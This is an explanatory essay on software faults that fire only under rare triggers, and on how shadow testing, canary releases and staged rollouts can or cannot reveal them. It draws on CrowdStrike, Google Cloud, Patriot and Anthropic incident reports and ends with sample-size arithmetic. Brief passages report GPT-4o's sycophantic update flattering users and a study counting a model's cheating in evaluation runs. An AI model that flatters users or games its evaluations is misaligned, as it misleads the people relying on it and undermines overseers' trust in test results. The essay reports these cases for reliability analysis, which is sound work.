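# Failures with rare triggers, and whether staged shadow testing can detect them

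## What shadow testing and staged rollout are, and which failures are at issue

Shadow testing and staged rollout are two ways to try a new version of a computer system on real inputs before everyone depends on it. In shadow testing, engineers run the new version on copies of live inputs and record its outputs, but only the old version's outputs are used. In a staged rollout, they release the new version to a small share of users or machines, then to larger shares, checking the results before each increase.

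Shadow testing and staged rollout exist because ordinary tests miss some failures. According to *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running reliable services, most of Google's incidents start when someone releases new code or a new configuration. Failures that need an unusual trigger are harder to catch. If a system has passed every test and run well for weeks, how likely is it to fail on some later input, and could a more cautious release have shown that in advance? In *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, KL, Korenkov and colleagues (2026) cite the CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 as a sign that even organisations with extensive testing remain exposed if they don't check a change enough while releasing it.

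### Faults that wait for a trigger

Suppose a mail filter labels each incoming message as wanted or junk, and the mail system deletes the junk. The engineers have written a new version that is faster and better at spotting junk, but it misreads one letter that occurs only in the alphabet of a language with few speakers. Everything after that letter turns to gibberish, which the filter labels as junk, so the mail system deletes wanted messages that contain the letter. The new version handles every other message correctly.

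The misreading code is a latent fault, a defect that has not yet caused a failure. The failure is the deletion of a wanted message. The trigger is whatever makes the fault cause a failure, here a wanted message that contains the letter.

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues drew much the same distinctions, using "dormant" for latent and "activation pattern" for the trigger. They also described a stage between fault and failure called an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, like the filter's gibberish. Many errors never lead to a failure. For example, if a junk message contains the letter, the filter garbles it and labels it junk, which happens to be correct.

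A trigger can be a single input, a setting, or a state that builds up over time, such as memory that slowly fills or server load that passes some level. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the faults left in large and complex software depend on combinations of internal state and outside requests that occur rarely and are very hard to reproduce.

The failure rate of such a fault, p, is the probability that an input drawn from a stated source causes a failure. If one message in a million at some firm is wanted and contains the letter, then p is one in a million for that firm's mail. The source has to be stated because p depends on it. At a newspaper that publishes in the small language, the same filter might delete half of its mail.

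An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. In *Quantifying Software Validation*, Musa and Ackerman (1989) advised testers to choose test cases in proportion to that profile, so that the failure rate in testing matches the one users will meet. They also noted that an input that works and one that fails may differ by a single bit out of thousands. Correct labels on a thousand messages that each differ by one letter from a message that triggers a failure are therefore weak evidence about how that message will be labeled.

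A grader is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether a recorded output is a failure. For the filter, it might be a program that counts crashes or an employee who reads a sample of the deleted mail.

### One version's path to full release

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text on programs that learn by trial and reward, gives a typical order of steps: offline evaluation, stress tests in a simulator, replay, shadow mode, a limited canary and then full deployment. Many organisations skip some of these steps. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists how the company reviewed new ChatGPT models at the time: offline and safety evaluations, hands-on checks by experts and a small trial among users. The list does not include a shadow step. At Meta, simple services may skip the shadow stage for speed. The invented filter goes through every step.

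Testing starts offline, on messages that the engineers wrote or collected, each with the correct label attached. No user's mail is at risk, and the result is a list of passes and failures. Engineers can make these tests much harsher than ordinary use, and a simulator can produce combinations that live traffic almost never would. But somebody has to think of a case before it can be tested, and the test machines never exactly match the production machines. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), who worked at Netflix, call a test environment that fully replicates production "challenging and perhaps impossible" to maintain. Nobody on the filter team has thought of the letter, so the filter passes.

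The next stage is replay, which runs the new version on recorded past inputs. The engineers feed the filter last month's mail and store its labels beside the old version's. That mail has already been delivered, so a wrong label harms no one. OpenAI does something similar with language models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Graders then checked these replies for misbehaviour.

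Replay is harder when the system takes actions as well as answering. For example, a coding agent that replayed old sessions with its real tools could change real files. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls replay with live tools potentially dangerous and describes a second language model that imitates the tools' responses.

In shadow testing, the new version of the filter gets a copy of each message as it arrives, while the old version's label still decides what happens to the original. Microsoft's *Shadow Testing* describes sending the same traffic to both versions, with engineers collecting the new version's responses for comparison without returning any to users. Google calls this traffic teeing. *Production-Driven Patch Generation and Validation* (2016) adds two precautions: the shadow version runs in a sandbox isolated from the real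 system, and it can read the production database but not write to it. As long as the isolation holds, a failure in the shadow version doesn't affect users.

Shadow testing gives engineers a log of what the new version would have done. *From Conventional Multi-Vendor Failover to Adaptive API Routing* (2026) describes an industrial case in which a program for choosing among outside service providers logged the provider it would have picked, while requests kept travelling by the old route. Operators reviewed those picks before they switched the program on. Such a log records the new version's outputs but not the effects they would have had. If the shadow filter labels a wanted message as junk, the log contains the wrong label, but the message still arrives, so the recipient has no reason to complain.

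There is some evidence that testing on live inputs catches problems that sandbox tests miss. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports an experiment on software upgrades for embodied agents, AI systems that control a body such as a robot. Tests in an isolated sandbox found 60% of the detected regressions (ways in which a new version is worse than the old), and shadow deployment found the other 40%. The paper's explanation is that a candidate can behave differently under live inputs, real timing and richer context. The regressions were changes such as more frequent retries and more aggressive proposals near the limits of what the agent may do. Such tendencies can show up across many inputs, so the 40% figure is little evidence that shadow testing would detect a fault that only one rare input triggers.

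The canary, named after the birds miners used to detect gas, is the first small group that receives a new version in real use. Google calls the rest of the service the control. Lindon and colleagues describe assigning users or traffic to the two groups at random, so that a difference between them points to the new version as the cause. From this stage on, the filter's labels take effect, so anyone in the canary group who is sent a wanted message containing the letter loses it.

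In exchange, the engineers can record consequences: errors, delays, complaints, and in OpenAI's trials the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They get fewer inputs, though, because a one percent canary receives only a hundredth of the mail, while a shadow copy can receive all of it.

After the canary, the release widens in stages. KL and colleagues explain that at Meta, a change goes first to a few machines or a small region and then to progressively more. After each step, an automatic checker watches the changed machines for a set period, often comparing them with a group of unchanged ones. If the result is bad, the release system rolls the change back or pauses. Each step exposes more people to possible harm and also yields more data. Some regressions appear only after hours of traffic, but the release can't wait indefinitely because others are queued behind it.

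At full release, the filter receives everyone's mail, so any user may lose a message. The engineers still have monitoring and user complaints, but they no longer have a group on the old version to compare against.

### Three questions that people often confuse

Even if the filter has come through every step with no recorded failure, it may still have failures that the test missed. Whether staged shadow testing can detect a failure with a rare trigger depends on whether the failure occurs during the test, whether anyone notices it, and whether the test's inputs resemble later ones. Doing well on one of these can't make up for doing badly on another.

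Whether the failure occurs during a test depends on p and on how many inputs the test runs. OpenAI gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a run of a million samples will probably miss. More testing raises the chance of seeing such a failure by an amount one can calculate. It helps less when the trigger is a condition rather than an input. Google warns that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at a quiet hour could handle many requests without triggering them.

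A failure can occur during a test without being noticed, and the test can then be recorded as a success. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe the general difficulty of telling the correct behaviour for a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) discusses a model by the software-testing researchers Ammann and Offutt that treats observation as a separate condition. The fault must make some part of the program's final state wrong, and the tester must also look at a part that is wrong.

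A grader that counts crashes would miss the filter's failure, because the filter doesn't crash. A grader that flags every disagreement with the old version would catch the lost message, but it would also flag every message that the new version gets right and the old one got wrong, and someone would have to review them all. Two numbers therefore describe a grader: its sensitivity (s), the share of real failures that it flags, and its false alarm rate (f), the share of correct outputs that it wrongly flags. KL and colleagues found that engineers who received mostly false alarms stopped investigating them.

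OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, in April 2025 was almost entirely of this sort. The company released an update that flattered people and encouraged their doubts and anger. Users in the small trial before release had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test that tracked sycophancy, and it went ahead because the trial results were good. A trial ten times larger that used the same ratings would presumably have produced the same good results with less uncertainty.

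The remaining factor is how closely the test's inputs resemble the later ones. Williams and colleagues argue that if the inputs are representative of real use, solving the problem of coverage is largely a matter of running enough of them and having a sensitive enough way to audit the results. That condition is demanding. A text from the National Academies Press defines the population to test as every possible scenario of use, including the infrequent and exceptional ones, each at its true frequency. Live traffic may come close to that standard for the current month, but OpenAI lists things that can make past traffic a poor guide to the future, including a major product change, a new tool, a world event and the season.

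If the mail service opens next spring in the region where people write with the rare letter, p will jump immediately, even though the code hasn't changed. Ten times as much of this winter's mail would have given the engineers a more precise estimate of p for this winter, but it would not have told them what p will be after the service expands.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar fault, which sent some requests for its Claude language models to the wrong servers, where the answers were worse. In early August 2025 the fault affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. At the end of the month, a routine change to how the company distributed requests among its servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, twenty times what a careful measurement in early August would have found.

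## Why a fault can stay hidden through many successful runs

A program usually gives the same result whenever it receives the same input in the same internal state. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that software doesn't wear out. Its faults are therefore present from the start, and on any given input it is either right or wrong. The randomness comes from its environment, which supplies inputs in an unpredictable order.

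Engineers therefore learn little from repeating a success under the same conditions. If the mail filter labels one newsletter correctly, it will label a million copies correctly, but the engineers will know no more about how it handles the rare letter. Successful runs are direct evidence only about the conditions that occurred during those runs. The faulty code behind the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 had run without trouble for months, and the faulty code behind the Google Cloud outage of June 2025 had done so for two weeks. In both cases, the condition that triggered the fault had not occurred before the outage.

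### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs a program called the sensor on each customer computer to watch for signs of attack. CrowdStrike releases new sensor code in stages, first to its own machines and then to early adopters. Between those releases, it sends the sensor small data files of detection patterns, which describe suspicious behaviour. Each pattern follows a template in the sensor's code that lists the fields a pattern can test.

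On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values, so customers' machines had a latent fault from that release onward.

The missing value had no effect for months because every pattern had a wildcard in field 21. A pattern specifies what to look for in each field, and a wildcard matches any value, so the sensor had no reason to read that field.

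CrowdStrike's automated tests consisted of 12 fixed cases, which the company had chosen to represent normal operation and ran on every supported version of Windows. The hand-picked patterns in these cases also all had a wildcard in field 21. Sensor releases went through endurance tests and fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of random or malformed inputs) as well. But the certification tests for Windows used the pattern files current at the time, and no pattern yet read field 21.

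On 5 March the company ran a stress test with a pattern that matched any possible value. Because the pattern matched constantly, it was useful for putting the machine under load, but it was a poor test of whether a particular value could be read.

The template passed, and CrowdStrike sent out the first live pattern the same day. Three more followed between 8 and 24 April. All four worked as expected, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

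At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company released two more patterns, one of which specified a value for field 21. A program called the Content Validator had approved both because it relied on the template's definition, which listed 21 values. The next time Windows notified the sensor of a message between programs, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 and read memory beyond the end of the list. Because the sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, this crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it.

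CrowdStrike gave three reasons for releasing the patterns: the stress test in March, its trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier patterns. Field 21 was never read while the earlier patterns ran, so their success could not show whether reading it was safe. They probably still looked like the best evidence of the three, because they had run on customers' machines for up to four and a half months. A single test with a specific value in field 21 would have been more informative, and CrowdStrike now runs such a test for every field.

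### Google Cloud's unused code path

Google's incident report on its outage of 12 June 2025, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, describes a similar sequence. Google Cloud rents out computing services. For each request to these services, a program called Service Control checks that the sender has permission and hasn't exceeded a quota, a limit on use. The program runs in every region, and each region has its own database of policies.

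On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The new code would run only after a certain change to the policy records, and nobody made such a change during the rollout, so each region kept handling requests correctly. This was good evidence that the new version hadn't broken the old checks, but it gave no evidence about whether the new check worked.

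Two weeks later, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the record to every region within seconds. Service Control read it, ran the new code for the first time, tried to use a missing value and crashed. The code had no error handling for that case, so every restart led to another crash.

*Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, which monitors internet services from outside, dates the first visible trouble to around 18:00 UTC, roughly 15 minutes after the policy change. The outage affected services including Spotify and Fitbit. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty path everywhere within 40. Recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes in one of the largest regions, where the restarting servers overloaded the database they all depended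 on.

In both outages, the company had released the faulty code gradually and then sent the triggering data everywhere at once. Google believes it would have caught the problem in staging if the new code had been behind a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on a feature for a few projects at a time.

### Four kinds of trigger

A test might not include a trigger for several reasons. The trigger may occur in ordinary traffic, but rarely. It may be absent until something else changes, as in the two outages. It may build up gradually while the system runs. Or the system may vary its own output at random, so that the same input succeeds on one run and fails on the next.

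Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a trigger that was uncommon but part of everyday use. Claude Code is a tool in which Anthropic's Claude models write and edit software. On 26 March 2026, the company made a change to save time and money when a user returned to a session left idle for more than an hour. The system was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again at every later turn of that session. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

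The change had passed human and automated reviews, several types of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Employees take breaks too, so their sessions could have revealed the bug, but two unrelated experiments helped hide it. One ran only inside the company and made the bug harder to reproduce. The other changed how the tool displayed the model's reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. The company later gave the faulty change and the related code to a newer model, Opus 4.7, which found the bug by reading them.

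More testing helps with a trigger like this if the inputs come from a source that contains it, such as real use. Suppose one real session in a thousand sits idle for over an hour. A hundred recorded sessions will probably include none of these, while ten thousand will include about ten. Ten thousand scripted sessions in which nobody pauses will include none.

If a fault's trigger is absent until something else changes, the failure rate during the test is zero. The expected number of failures is the number of inputs multiplied by that rate, so a billion inputs would produce none. Even if Google had spread its rollout over a year, the fault would not have appeared without the policy change.

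In December 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found such a fault that had gone undetected for many years. Its engineers had used a killswitch, a control for turning off a rule quickly, for the first time on a type of rule that hands a request on to a second set of rules. The code correctly skipped the second set, but then failed when it tried to look up that set's results, which did not exist.

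Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026 had a more complicated trigger. ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces the company's statement. In July, Microsoft began a staged rollout of a change to the servers that pass traffic to Outlook, Teams and other services. The rollout took several weeks, and the change then ran worldwide for more than three months with no sign of trouble. But it contained a fault that could make a server stop responding under certain kinds of load.

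About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved Teams traffic onto the same servers that handled Outlook. Nearly 14% of the servers' capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. Microsoft considers both events manageable on their own, and moving traffic this way is part of normal operations. The two events together were enough to trigger the fault at the busiest time of the American working day, when demand was highest. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), more than 80% of the servers in North America were unresponsive at the worst point.

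Microsoft had tested the servers under heavy load, but with a different mix of traffic and mostly on older machines with fewer processor cores. Day reports in *Microsoft bug undetected in data centres since July triggered global outage* that the company usually tests updates on weaker machines to see whether they cause trouble at the weakest point. That is reasonable for most faults, but this one did more damage on newer machines with more cores. The old machines would probably have kept passing the same load tests however many times Microsoft repeated them.

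The long period without failures also slowed the repair. When a system breaks, engineers often start by undoing recent updates. Microsoft tried this, but it had no effect because the faulty change was months old.

### Triggers that build up over time

Some faults cause a failure only after a system has run long enough. The Patriot, an American air defence missile system, had such a fault during the Gulf War of 1991. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, which audits for the US Congress, explains how the fault worked.

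When the Patriot's radar detects a missile, its computer predicts where the missile will be a moment later and examines only that part of the sky, which is called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment it was switched on, and the computer had to convert that count to seconds using numbers only 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, so the result was slightly too small. The error grew in proportion to the count, as the figures from GAO show:

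| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After running for about 20 hours, a Patriot missile battery could not track a target because the target lay outside the range gate, the area where the radar looked for it. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for more than 100 hours when an Iraqi Scud missile approached. The battery didn't engage it, and the Scud hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

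The designers expected the Patriot to move often and to run for only a few hours in one place. Switching it off and on took about a minute and reset its clock to zero, so a battery that moved regularly would never have accumulated much error. The Army also modified the software six times during the conflict, and each installation required a shutdown of at least an hour. Those shutdowns would also have reset the clock, so frequent updates can hide a fault of this kind.

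On 11 February, Israeli forces, who had attached data recorders to their Patriots, warned that the range gate shifted by 20% after the system had run for eight hours. American commanders had decided against using recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Army officials thought the Israeli case was unusual, because they assumed other users didn't run the system for eight hours at a time.

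They wrote a correction, but it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. In the meantime they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. They could have calculated a figure from the Israeli data. If the gate shifts by 20% in eight hours, it shifts by 50% in 20 hours, at which point the system loses the target. According to GAO, officials never did this calculation.

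Boeing found a slower fault of the same kind in its 787 airliner before it caused an accident. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained in a Federal Register rule (2015) that a software counter in each generator's control unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. The unit would then go into a safe mode and stop supplying electricity. The rule doesn't give the counter's size, but a common type of 32-bit counter overflows after about 248 days if it ticks a hundred times a second.

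An airliner has several generators so that it can survive the loss of one. But if a crew switched on all four main control units at the same time, their counters would overflow together and the aircraft would lose all its alternating current, possibly in flight. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2018) replaced that order with a requirement to install new software.

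Engineers need longer runs, not more short ones, to find a fault like this. A thousand Patriots that each ran for ten hours would have logged 10,000 hours without losing a target, but a single one left on would have failed on its first day. Similarly, a canary group that restarts after a week will never reach day 248, however large the group is.

Butler and Finelli write that if the chance of failure changes with time, testers would need a separate estimate for each point in the system's working life, with the system in the state it would have reached by then. That is a lot of work if testers don't know which state matters. But if engineers know about a counter, they can set it close to its limit and watch what happens over the next hour.

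### When the output itself varies

The mail filter always gives the same message the same label, but most language models can give different answers to the same question. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the system draws one at random according to those probabilities. A model that answers a question correctly on one run may therefore fail on the same question in another.

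The elicitation probability is the probability that a single sampled response to a fixed query shows a given behaviour. If that probability is one in a thousand for some harmful reply, a test that runs the query once will miss it 99.9% of the time. Running the query again is worthwhile, although it wouldn't be for the filter. The failure rate p is the average of these probabilities over all queries, weighted by how often each occurs in real use. A query that makes up 1% of traffic and fails once in a thousand samples adds one in 100,000 to p.

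Faults in the surrounding software can also change the probabilities. On 25 August 2025, Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on some of the servers that run Claude. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer. Anthropic removed the configuration on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

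Other failures look random to users but have a cause that a test may not include. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their system occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they wrote a workaround. In August 2025 they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The workaround had been hiding a second fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that a server processes together).

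The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had turned on debugging tools. Repeating a prompt can expose a fault like this only if the test servers sometimes run under the conditions that trigger it. If they always use a safe batch size, the prompt will succeed every time.

### What Anthropic's tests missed

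Those two faults overlapped with the routing fault of August 2025, which sent some requests to the wrong servers. As usual, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, had engineers try the models by hand, and released changes to small canary groups first. Even so, users reported worse answers for weeks before the company identified the causes.

One reason is that the evaluations were not sensitive enough. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a model that occasionally produced a bad token could still finish a task and get a good score. The results also varied from run to run even when nothing was wrong, so a small decline was hard to detect. Running more of the same evaluations would have reduced this noise, but the scores would still have missed mistakes that Claude recovered from.

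The routing fault was also much rarer on Amazon's and Google's services than on Anthropic's own. At its peak, it affected 0.18% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's. An engineer testing on Google's service would have needed more than 250,000 requests to expect even one to be misrouted.

The fault also affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users active during the routing fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server as the first. Other users saw nothing wrong, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

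Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation by limiting when engineers can read conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routine change that had made the routing fault worse that day. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish better between working and broken versions. It also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users, where a fault like the routing error would show up.

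## How many test cases it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose the mail filter fails on one message in a million, and the engineers test it on messages drawn at random from the firm's mail. Each message has a 99.9999% chance of causing no failure. If the messages are independent, meaning that the outcome for one doesn't change the odds for the next, the engineers can multiply these chances together. With a failure rate of p, the chance that n inputs cause no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

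1 − (1 − p)^n

A failure that occurs on average once per million messages has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a test of a million messages. Tests of that size include one failure on average, but some include two or three, and 37% include none.

To plan a test, engineers can choose the chance they want, C, and solve for the number of inputs:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so an even chance of seeing a failure takes about 0.7/p inputs, a 95% chance takes about 3/p, and a 99% chance takes about 4.6/p.

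| Failure rate | Inputs for a 50% chance | Inputs for a 95% chance | Inputs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in a million | 693,147 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |
| 1 in 10 million | 6,931,472 | 29,957,322 | 46,051,700 |

Detecting a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many inputs. Raising the chance of seeing it from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more. In OpenAI's example, a failure happens once in ten million conversations, so a test of one million conversations has a 9.5% chance of including one. All these figures assume that the grader recognises every failure. If it misses half of them, the test needs twice as many inputs.

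### What a clean test rules out

In practice, engineers don't know p and want to learn about it from the test. If n inputs cause no failure, they can work out how high p could be before that result would be surprising. Statisticians usually call a result surprising if its chance is below 5%, so they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p. The solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends this formula for small medical trials. For larger tests, the bound is very close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

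The rule became popular in medicine. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback retell an example from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent (a substance that makes scans clearer) that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old one. The old agent would also cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time, so this record gives little reason to switch.

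In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues gave the same warning to surgeons who reported series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They recommended the 3/n rule for series of more than 30 patients.

By the same arithmetic, a million clean tests of a computer service are compatible with up to three failures per million requests. If the service handles a billion requests a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Rose, 2026) argues that language models have so many users that behaviour too rare to observe in testing will still occur after release.

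The bound applies to whatever unit the engineers counted. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* uses the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can conclude that fewer than about 15% of pages contain one. If the proofreader had checked 20 sentences, the limit would be 15% of sentences, which is a much weaker result. A thousand clean conversations and a thousand clean replies both give a bound of 0.3%, but the bound on replies is weaker because a long conversation contains many replies.

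### What 95% confidence means

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains what 95% confidence in a bound on the failure rate usually means. Software with a failure rate above the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test.

If a firm writes 100 versions of a program, each of which fails on slightly more than three inputs in a million, and tests each version on a million inputs, about 95 versions will fail at least once. The other five or so will pass, and the engineers will underestimate how often those versions fail.

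The 5% is the share of bad versions that pass, not the share of passing versions that are bad. If every version the firm writes is bad, every version that passes is bad too. To work out how likely a passing version is to be good, the engineers would also need some idea of how good their versions usually are, which they can't get from the test.

The upper bound is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the subject when the newborn daughter of one of them, Smith, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The same screening programme had previously tested about 13,000 babies without a positive result, so by the rule of three, the test's false positive rate was at most 3 in 13,000. Using that bound as a cautious estimate of the rate would understate the chance that the baby had the disorder. It gives less than 2%, while Winkler and colleagues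 calculated about 5% from their best estimate of the false positive rate.

The 95% guarantee also depends on how the engineers decide when to stop testing. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The design allowed it to fail in at most one emergency in 1,000. The power company agreed to run 5,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99% confidence that it met this limit.

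If the software failed partway through, the engineers would repair it and test it again. But if they repeated the same test until the software passed, it would eventually pass even if the repairs achieved nothing. Software with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 emergencies has a 1% chance of passing each time, so it would need about 100 attempts on average.

Littlewood and Wright therefore count all the testing so far, including the failures. With one failure, the total has to reach 6,636 emergencies, and with two it has to reach 8,403. If the first failure comes on the 1,000th emergency, the repaired software has to handle about 5,600 more without a failure. This method still assumes that the repair doesn't introduce a new fault.

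A similar problem arises when a developer keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good enough. An ordinary bound holds for a number of tests fixed in advance, but repeated checking gives the developer many chances to stop when the results look good by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the chance that the next run will show a kind of failure that no earlier run has shown. This bound stays valid however often the developer checks.

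### Estimating a rate and comparing two versions

A single failure proves that a fault exists, which may be all engineers need to find and repair it, but it is a poor guide to how often the fault causes failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 1 in a million takes about ten million samples. That is more than 30 times the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

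The precision of an estimated failure rate depends on the number of failures observed. If one sample in 100,000 fails, ten million samples contain about 100 failures, and that count typically varies by about 10 from one test to the next. *Do more observations bring more information in rare events?* (2025) reports a similar effect in simulations of tests for whether a measured quantity is related to a rare event. Adding more rare events improved the tests, but adding more ordinary cases did not.

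In a shadow test or a canary, the engineers usually want to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version fails once in 10,000 inputs and the new one fails twice. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing new versions of AI agents, uses a standard formula for the number of inputs that each version needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value of z₁ sets how often the test gives a false alarm when the versions are equally good, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate. The value of z₂ sets the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% power. The formula then gives:

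(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.00029995 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

So each version needs about 235,000 inputs, compared with 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing the old version fail once. Engineers who only want to know whether the new version is worse can use a one-sided test, for which z₁ is about 1.64, but they would still need about 185,000 inputs per version.

The number is so large because small failure counts vary a lot by chance. Suppose the new version's true failure rate is twice the old one's. With 30,000 inputs each, the old version fails three times on average and the new one six times, but about one time in five the new version will fail no more often than the old one. With 235,000 inputs each, the averages are about 24 and 47, and a gap of that size seldom disappears by chance.

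Smaller differences need far more data. Detecting a 10% rise in the failure rate, from 1 in 10,000 to 1.1 in 10,000, takes about 16 million inputs per version.

If two versions of a model both pass a test without a failure, the result does little to show which is safer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a benchmark of 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in 1,000 would pass without a failure 59% of the time. A model that does so half as often would pass 77% of the time, so a clean result is only weak evidence that a model is the safer of the two. A benchmark of this size can be informative at higher failure rates. Kaur notes that 299 prompts without a failure are enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence. But by the comparison formula, showing that a new model has halved that rate takes about 4,670 prompts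 per model.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) met this problem in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, extra training to write secure code for comparing two secret passwords or tokens. An insecure comparison takes slightly more or less time depending on the secret, which can help an attacker guess it. The original and retrained models typically produced no insecure code in 2,000 attempts each, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts in total to show that it had.

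Reichherzer and colleagues also point out that AI companies and researchers often report finding zero cases of a failure. They cite a study that found no cases of a certain kind of cheating in 2,800 runs of a model. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with a rate of up to about 1 in 930.

Engineers can sometimes use fewer inputs by running both versions on the same ones, as a shadow test does. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for comparing language models. If both models tend to fail on the same questions, comparing them question by question removes some of the random variation. Suppose the new filter has all the old filter's faults plus one more that doubles the failure rate. Every failure of the old version then appears in both logs and cancels out, and the number of inputs needed falls from 235,000 to about 78,000. If the two versions fail on completely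 different messages, using the same inputs gives almost no advantage.

### Failure rates too low to test

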